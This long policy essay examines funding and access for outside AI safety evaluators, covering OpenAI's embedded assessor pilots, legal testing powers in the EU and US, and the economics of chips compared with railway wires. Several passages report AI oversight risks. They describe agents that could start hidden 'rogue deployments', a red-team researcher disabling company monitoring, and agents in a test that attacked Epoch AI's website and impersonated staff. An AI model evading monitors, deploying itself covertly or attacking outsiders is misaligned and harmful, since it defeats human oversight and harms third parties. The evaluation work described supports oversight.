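OpenAI's earlier contracts gave it much more control over publication. According to extracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers had to submit any publication for written approval, and the results of tests on unreleased models counted as confidential. OpenAI offered all its testers payment or free use of its models. Payment never depended on the results, and some testers declined it.

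In September 2026 OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ in important details.

Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team is checking four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their controls, that tough tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI supplies the models, records, tools and compute for the first stage.

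OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these terms in full. Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm a statement, which protects Apollo's credibility, but its report could still omit an employee's account of a safety problem that Apollo can't verify independently.

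Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is spending six weeks on OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it takes no payment, while OpenAI covers compute, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

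Under the strictest term, Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but can't publish any results about it. The committee will get the full report, but the public will see results only for released models and so will miss much of what embedded assessors were meant to reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release.

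METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first looks for misbehaviour during the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The second would test the systems that monitor OpenAI's AI agents, but METR and OpenAI have agreed to it only provisionally. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, instead produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, a role Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

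In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable, and researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). The limits may prevent Apollo from definitively answering its main questions.

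### What limits evaluators in practice

A lack of compute directly limits some tests. OpenAI has found that giving a model more compute during a test can significantly change how well it performs, especially on tasks such as hacking where success is easy to check. Suppose a model breaks into a test system on 2% of independent attempts. An evaluator with enough compute for 100 attempts has an 87% chance of seeing it succeed, while one with enough for only ten has an 18% chance and may well report that the model cannot do it.

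Test results also depend on the software around a model. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did better on long hacking exercises when its software condensed earlier work to keep the important details available. An outside tester without such software would underestimate the model.

Before publicly releasing the weights of its two gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI retrained the models to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a criminal might achieve with them. It asked outside experts to review its method and results but not to repeat the work, because few organisations outside the major laboratories had the infrastructure and expertise. After the release, a public test facility with enough processors and skilled staff could have run such an experiment without OpenAI's help.

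Staff shortages are more common. Barnes has said that METR's main constraint is growing its research team, and that fundraising limits hiring because AI companies pay so much. If all six METR staff at Anthropic are technical, they make up about a quarter of METR's technical team, and METR has also agreed to work at OpenAI. It could hardly place teams of that size in all four companies that took part in its first Frontier Risk Report and still develop new tests.

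Evaluators can be short of time even when a company cooperates. In 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from them (TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). More money would not have given METR more time, because OpenAI chose the release date.

What evaluators can conclude depends most on their access to internal models and information. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission,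 but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the depth of access allowed it to state the second conclusion without the caveats that earlier projects had needed.

One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. If the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have detected the plan almost immediately. In October 2026, after a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR reported several ways an agent could avoid monitoring there. Testing the released models from outside could not have revealed these weaknesses, because they were in the companies' own systems.

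Evaluators can also improve a company's safety case by reading it closely. In spring 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from its models automating AI research was low (METR, 2026). METR used non-public material and found the argument inadequately supported. Anthropic then prepared changes, and METR published an updated review alongside the original. The review needed skilled readers and confidential documents but little compute.

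A publicly financed facility could therefore supply processors, secure rooms and shared testing software, and pay better salaries if its pay rules allowed, but it could not give evaluators early access to a model, delay the model's release or let them question the developer's employees.

### Legal powers to test

The European Union has the strongest evaluation power now in force. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the company's documents are not enough to show whether it is complying, or when the office needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union.

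The EU's AI Office can ask for access to a model through the company's API or by other technical means, including source code. It must give its reasons and set a deadline. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict a model's sale in the EU.

This settles access for models on the European market, but not for everything that happens inside a company. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can examine systems a company has only tested internally. Many of the problems METR found were of this internal kind.

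The EU AI Act sets no levy on AI companies to pay for these evaluations, though member states may be charged for help they request from experts on the Commission's scientific panel. The Act requires the Commission to designate testing support structures, which could become public test facilities, but it doesn't guarantee them compute. The EU's Digital Services Act already provides a model for a levy. It requires very large online platforms to pay an annual fee towards the cost of their own supervision, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income.

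The US Congress had three main proposals before it in early December 2026, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would do this without setting binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
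- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A new regulator in the Commerce Department would depend on annual appropriations unless Congress also let it charge fees. Funding would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because a company would lose sales every week that a staff shortage delayed its approval. AI companies might then offer to pay fees, like those the FDA charges, in return for faster reviews, and Congress should protect the regulator's independence at that point.

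Evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would come closest to the bank examiners in Anthropic's comparison. They would work for the government, so a company could not choose or remove them. They would still need compute inside the company, which would be the obvious supplier.

Audit rules may develop without a new law. Fortune (2026) reported in January on the launch of AVERI, an institute founded by a former OpenAI policy chief. AVERI proposes "AI Assurance Levels", the lowest of which involves limited outside testing similar to current practice, while higher levels require deeper access. Such a scale would let insurers or governments ask for a particular depth of audit, whoever paid for it.

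### Arguments for each source of money

Public funding has an advantage over the other sources because a government can compel access and act on what it learns. METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic, but a regulator could order a change without publishing such evidence first. Governments can also run tests that involve classified information.

The main objection to government funding is that governments are unreliable funders and want their own AI companies to succeed. The gap between the British and American budgets shows how much funding depends on politics. Civil service pay also makes hiring harder. Contracts with outside evaluators, like METR's with the AI Office, partly solve this because a non-profit can set its own salaries. A budget fixed for several years would help make funding more reliable and limit political pressure.

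Industry funding makes the companies that create the risk pay for checking it. It is also the easiest to expand. Split equally among the four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, the $15 million that METR wanted for its three lines of work would cost each less than $4 million. OpenAI argues that assessors need stable funding and says it never ties payment to results.

Even so, a company can choose not to invite a critical assessor back, as Gujarat's plants could before the reform. The payer may also control what the public learns about the relationship. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the non-profit Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch's contract prevented it from disclosing the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. Epoch later admitted that it should have pushed harder for openness.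 A compulsory levy, with someone other than the companies choosing the assessors, would avoid most of these problems.

Philanthropic funding can move quickly and avoid both governments and companies. METR could pursue Frontier Risk Reports, a new kind of project, partly because donors were willing to pay for them. But a few donors may dominate. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) in October 2026, after $8.5 million in April 2025. Donors can also leave without explanation, and some wealthy supporters of AI safety have invested in AI companies. METR's ban on gifts from employees of frontier AI companies addresses only part of that problem.

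Donors also can't make a company give evaluators access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded work "may not amount to much" if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. Donors are better placed to pay for methods that others can use. METR has made Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests in the cloud, available to anyone, and at least one government unit has adopted it.

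## Measured differences between railway track and AI compute

Testing software such as METR's Hawk runs on chips, which a funder can buy or rent. European states bought their railway wires and have used them for decades. Chips go out of date much sooner, so chips bought for the same price cost far more per year of use.

### What a year of ownership costs

An annuity converts a purchase price into equal yearly payments that repay it, with interest, over the asset's life. Discounting n equal payments at interest rate r and setting their total equal to the purchase price gives

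yearly payment = price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At 4% interest, €1 billion of overhead wire that lasts 40 years costs about €51 million a year, while €1 billion of chips that last five years costs about €225 million a year. Without interest, the figures would be €25 million for the wire and €200 million for the chips.

Interest therefore makes up half the yearly cost of the wire but only a ninth of the yearly cost of the chips. Governments can usually borrow more cheaply than companies. A company that needs a 10% return would have to earn about €102 million a year from the wire, twice what the state needs, and about €264 million from the chips, only 17% more than the state. Cheap public borrowing is thus a strong reason for states to finance wires but a weak reason to finance chips.

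### Wires that went out of date

Forty years is a reasonable life for railway assets. Kshirsagar notes that track laid in the 1880s was still economically viable in the 1920s. The 1983 federal study assessed electrification over 56 years. With a life that long, the yearly cost of €1 billion of wire would fall to €45 million.

But a design for railway wires can be out of date within a few years. In 1980 Union Pacific designed overhead wires for its main lines in Nebraska, Wyoming and Utah. Dick and colleagues found that the design left too little clearance for railcars carrying containers stacked two high, which Union Pacific began running in 1982. The designers also planned one substation for every 44 miles of track, to supply trains with up to 18,000 horsepower, but some trains now have more than 30,000.

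Union Pacific ranked 13 sources of uncertainty, from fuel prices to inflation, but did not include a change in the size of its trains. The railroad did not plan to start detailed engineering until 1985, so it would have had time to correct the drawings. If it had put up the overhead wires at once, it would have had to raise them or give up stacking containers on those lines.

Overhead wires can also become unnecessary. BC Rail's coal branch ran electric trains for only about 15 years, partly because newer diesel locomotives produced less exhaust and could use the tunnels without special ventilation. Over a 15-year life, €1 billion of wire costs about €90 million a year.

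Railways can often adapt wires that no longer suit their trains, for example by adding a substation, but nobody can upgrade an installed chip to match a newer one.

### How long AI chips stay useful

Estimates of a chip's useful life run from one year to ten, mainly because people mean different things by "useful".

Few chips wear out quickly. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from an American supercomputing centre where staff had to replace six of 1,056 AI processors, a rate below 1% a year. Large cloud companies withdrew several older types after seven to nine years, although the chips still worked.

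The best evidence on a public facility comes from Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that Jean Zay's processors do intensive work for five to six years and are busy 85–94% of the time during that period. The centre then moves them to lighter work for several more years.

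The loudest dispute is over how long companies assume in their accounts that their machines will last. A company spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life, so assuming a longer life raises this year's profit. Big cloud and AI companies used to assume three or four years for servers and now assume five or six. The investor Michael Burry estimates that these longer assumed lives will lead the industry to understate its costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

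In early 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened that of most of its servers to five and a half years. Amazon also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) argues that such differences do not prove that anyone is manipulating profits, because companies replace similar machines on different schedules. A company that sells its servers after three years should subtract the expected resale price from their cost. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says that software can keep old hardware productive for longer.

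*How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes whether a chip still works from whether it is still a good investment, which this dispute treats as the same question. A working chip can be a bad investment because the same money would now buy much more computing. Resale prices give some idea of how much value chips lose. According to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of building clusters from discarded processors, the second-hand price of an Nvidia A100 had fallen by 84% to $1,900 by March 2026, almost six years after its release, or about 27% a year on average. The older V100 had lost more than 99% of its price and sold for $60.

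Kshirsagar gives the shortest estimate, one to three years, but it concerns companies competing against rivals with the newest chips. A safety tester does not face that competition, so it can develop methods and study openly available models on processors that a frontier company no longer wants. Five to six years seems a sensible assumption for a public testing facility, though a shortage of electricity could shorten it. At a site with no spare power, each old chip uses electricity that a newer one would turn into more computing.

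The dispute over how long chips last hardly affects the comparison with rail. At 4% interest, €1 billion of chips costs about €360 million a year if they last three years, €191 million if they last six and €123 million if they last ten. Even chips that last ten years cost more than twice as much per year as €1 billion of wire that lasts 40.

### The falling cost of AI

The cost of a given level of AI performance is falling even faster than the resale value of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

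The decline is fastest just after AI first reaches a level, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to ten-fold a year. It also cites earlier work with results from about three-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test, so the decline itself is much more certain than its rate.

Roodman and Bye found that the cost of AI performance fell six times faster than the cost of compute, which implies that compute gets cheaper by about a third a year. Most of the rest of the fall in the cost of AI performance probably comes from more efficient models and software, which an owner can run on existing chips, so a chip need not lose twelve thirteenths of its value every year.

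Long-term ownership still becomes less attractive, for two reasons. First, a fixed task needs less and less computing. If efficiency accounts for all of the remaining fall, a state that bought enough chips for a particular set of tests would need only about an eighth of them a year later. Second, with each year's delay, others can buy the same chips for less.

The annuity formula doesn't show this second cost because it spreads payments evenly. Suppose €1 billion of chips loses a third of its value each year. In the first year the owner loses €333 million in value and pays €40 million in interest, a total of €373 million. In the fifth year the total is only about €74 million. Leaving new chips in an unfinished building therefore wastes their most expensive year, whereas new wires waiting for trains cost little more than the interest. Construction managers usually limit the loss by taking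 delivery of the chips last.

Renting does not remove the loss, because the seller has to recover it through the hourly price. But a renter can buy fewer hours next year, move to newer chips and negotiate a lower price. Suppose a tester needs one million processor-hours a year. At a fixed price of €3 an hour, it would pay €15 million over five years. If it instead paid a market price that started at €3 and fell by a third each year, it would pay about €7.8 million.

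The price might not fall that fast while processors are scarce. In October 2026 Microsoft's finance chief told analysts that demand for its cloud still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). A tester that bought hours only when it needed them might find none for sale in the week before a model's release. A contract that guaranteed hours for several years but reset the price annually would protect the tester from shortages and from overpaying if prices fell.

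Evaluators should not expect their bills to fall 13-fold a year. An ordinary customer can switch to a cheaper model that does the same job, but an evaluator has to examine the newest model, however much it costs to run.

### Private spending and public programmes

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Some of this pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

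The first phase of the EU's gigafactories has roughly €2 billion of public money behind it, about what the four companies spent each day that quarter. In less than two weeks, they spend as much as the US freight railroad industry invests in a year.

The argument for public railway wires assumes that private owners will not invest, which is not true of AI compute in general. AI companies are investing more cash than their businesses bring in, so the more likely danger is that they build too much. Over the past year, Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from a surplus of $14.8 billion to a deficit of $42.4 billion.

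If the boom ends, the owners of the chips will take most of the loss, and renters will probably pay less. Kshirsagar doubts that leftover chips would help new companies compete, since the strongest firms would still have newer ones. But testers could make good use of two-year-old chips, so a public body that had not bought at the peak could get computing cheaply.

European governments supply enough of the money for rail to decide what gets built, while no public compute programme has anything like that influence over the chip market. Evaluation is different because it costs so little. METR wanted $15 million for 2026, which the four companies spend in about ten minutes.

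### Renting at a distance and choosing a supplier

Railway track is useful only to trains that run where it was laid. Compute is much less tied to a place, because a tester in Brussels can rent processors in Finland or Texas and read the results immediately.

Being able to rent compute from elsewhere matters most where building is slow. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modelled the finances of the same mid-sized data centre in ten countries. It estimated that a one-year delay would cost an American site more than $500 million over its life, more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Germany had the longest timelines and ranked last. A German testing body can avoid the wait for construction by renting existing capacity elsewhere, but track in Finland cannot carry rail traffic within Germany.

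The same model suggests that subsidies have little influence on where companies build. Chips and other computing equipment cost about the same everywhere and make up the large majority of the capital cost, so only a very large subsidy would change the ranking. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on such a profitable industry, and favor faster permits and grid connections instead.

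Renting compute abroad carries political risk. The United States had around 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the EU had less than 5%, so European testers who rent abroad would mostly depend on American suppliers and American law. A government that worries about losing access in a dispute has reason to keep some capacity at home or in a country it trusts, though it doesn't need to own the chips.

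Compute also has competing sellers. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft's Azure cloud grew by 48%, and Amazon reported high demand. Cloud customers can compare offers, so a government has less need to regulate the hourly price. Usually only one railway line connects two towns, which is why European law controls the track access charge.

Competition does not solve the problem of independence, because Google develops its own frontier models, while Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic. It also does not give testers access to closed models.

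### Security for unreleased models

Thieves steal copper wire from railways, but the railway notices and can replace it. Someone who copies the weights of an AI model leaves the original in place, and no one can take the copy back. A company will want strong assurances before it lets an unreleased model run on somebody else's computer.

The test itself can also cause harm. In October 2026, AI agents in an outside safety evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs tried to break into Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff. Epoch AI, which had no part in the test, said the agents did not reach any private data. An evaluator therefore needs to control what a model can reach, record what it does and be able to stop it.

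These requirements conflict with cheap remote rental. Testing a closed model on the developer's machines keeps the weights in the company, but the tester then relies on the developer for much of the record of the test. The alternative is a small, secure, publicly controlled site with its own network and vetted staff.

A secure site is more like a railway than a rented processor is. It stays in one place, takes time to build and approve, and can house several generations of chips. It also needs guards, software updates and monitoring every year, so a construction grant would cover only part of its cost.

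### Which parts of AI infrastructure last

The parts of AI infrastructure last for very different lengths of time. Jean Zay's building is more than 50 years old, and its operators expect the power equipment to last 25 years and the cooling 20. Amazon writes off its buildings over up to 40 years. The costs in the table use the annuity formula at 4%.

| Part | How long it stays useful | Yearly cost of €1 billion | Fit with railway track and wires |
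|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, including secure sites | 40–50 years | €47–51 million | Good |
| Power connections and cooling | 20–25 years | €64–74 million | Good |
| Technical standards | Possibly decades, if widely adopted | Mostly salaries | Partial |
| Test methods and software | Several years, with updates | Mostly salaries | Weak |
| Trained staff | As long as they stay | Salaries | Weak |
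| Chips | 5–6 years of heavy use | €191–225 million | Weak |
| Individual benchmarks | Months to a few years | Mostly salaries | Very weak |

The comparison with rail holds best for buildings, power connections and secure sites, which outlast the chips. For example, when the Jean Zay centre added 1,456 new processors in 2024, it used the power and cooling systems it had in 2020, according to Léobet and colleagues.

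The durable parts of an AI compute site account for only a small share of its cost, which weakens the comparison with rail. Suppose a €1 billion site consists of €700 million of chips that last five years and €300 million of buildings and power equipment that last 25. The chips are 70% of the purchase price but 89% of the yearly cost. A state could pay for the long-lived part, as it does with railway wires, and leave the chips to a company or rent time on them. That would help get a site built but would do little to make computing cheaper for testers.

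Standards cost little to write and can outlast all the equipment built to them, as Europe's incompatible railway voltages have. Countries should agree on a common way to describe tests and report results before each builds its own system around a different one.

Test methods go out of date more slowly than the questions they use. A sound method for estimating how often a model breaks into a computer can be reused on the next model, with computers that are harder to break into. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that government statisticians assume that software lasts three to five years and that business research loses 10–40% of its value annually. Test methods and software probably fall within that range.

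A single benchmark can become useless much sooner. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models now reach the ceiling within months on tests meant to challenge them for years. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written to be hard for AI and to favour human experts. A benchmark that a funder pays for once is therefore close to disposable, while paying a team to keep writing new ones is more like paying for track maintenance.

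Models also lose value quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* attributes this to competitors' releases, since models do not wear out. A state that built its own frontier model would have to keep training new ones to stay near the frontier. Test results also become outdated, because findings about one version are weak evidence about its replacement.

### Steady funding against asset life

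One objection is that asset life matters less than whether funding continues. States pay for many short-lived things, including medicines and nurses' time. Railways also need constant spending, as Railtrack's failure to replace cracked rails showed.

Jean Zay supports this view. Its operators have extended it four times, and its newest section is in use about 88% of the time. Public ownership of short-lived chips can evidently work where the funder keeps renewing its funding. The objection is even stronger for evaluation, where most of the cost is salaries.

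Private owners can keep replacing short-lived equipment because they recover their investment quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) reports that a new data centre's revenue and profits typically exceed the initial outlay after only a few quarters. A facility that gives free hours to safety testers has no such income, so it depends on its funder whenever equipment needs replacing.

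Asset life still determines how much damage a missed payment does. If a government loses interest after five years, trains can go on using the wires for decades with modest maintenance, but a facility with chips of the same age will soon have little to offer. A state that buys chips therefore has to decide whether to buy them again roughly once in every parliament. Such decisions can be reversed, as when Britain shelved a supercomputer project and later revived it.

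A funder can prepare to replace its chips by saving from the day they start running. At 4% interest, replacing €1 billion of chips after five years means setting aside about €185 million a year. If compute keeps getting cheaper, a smaller fund would buy the same capacity, but testers will probably need more capacity as models grow. A government that cannot promise such a fund would do better to buy access time under a multi-year contract. It could then spend any one-off money on secure rooms and power connections, which would still be usable after a budget cut.
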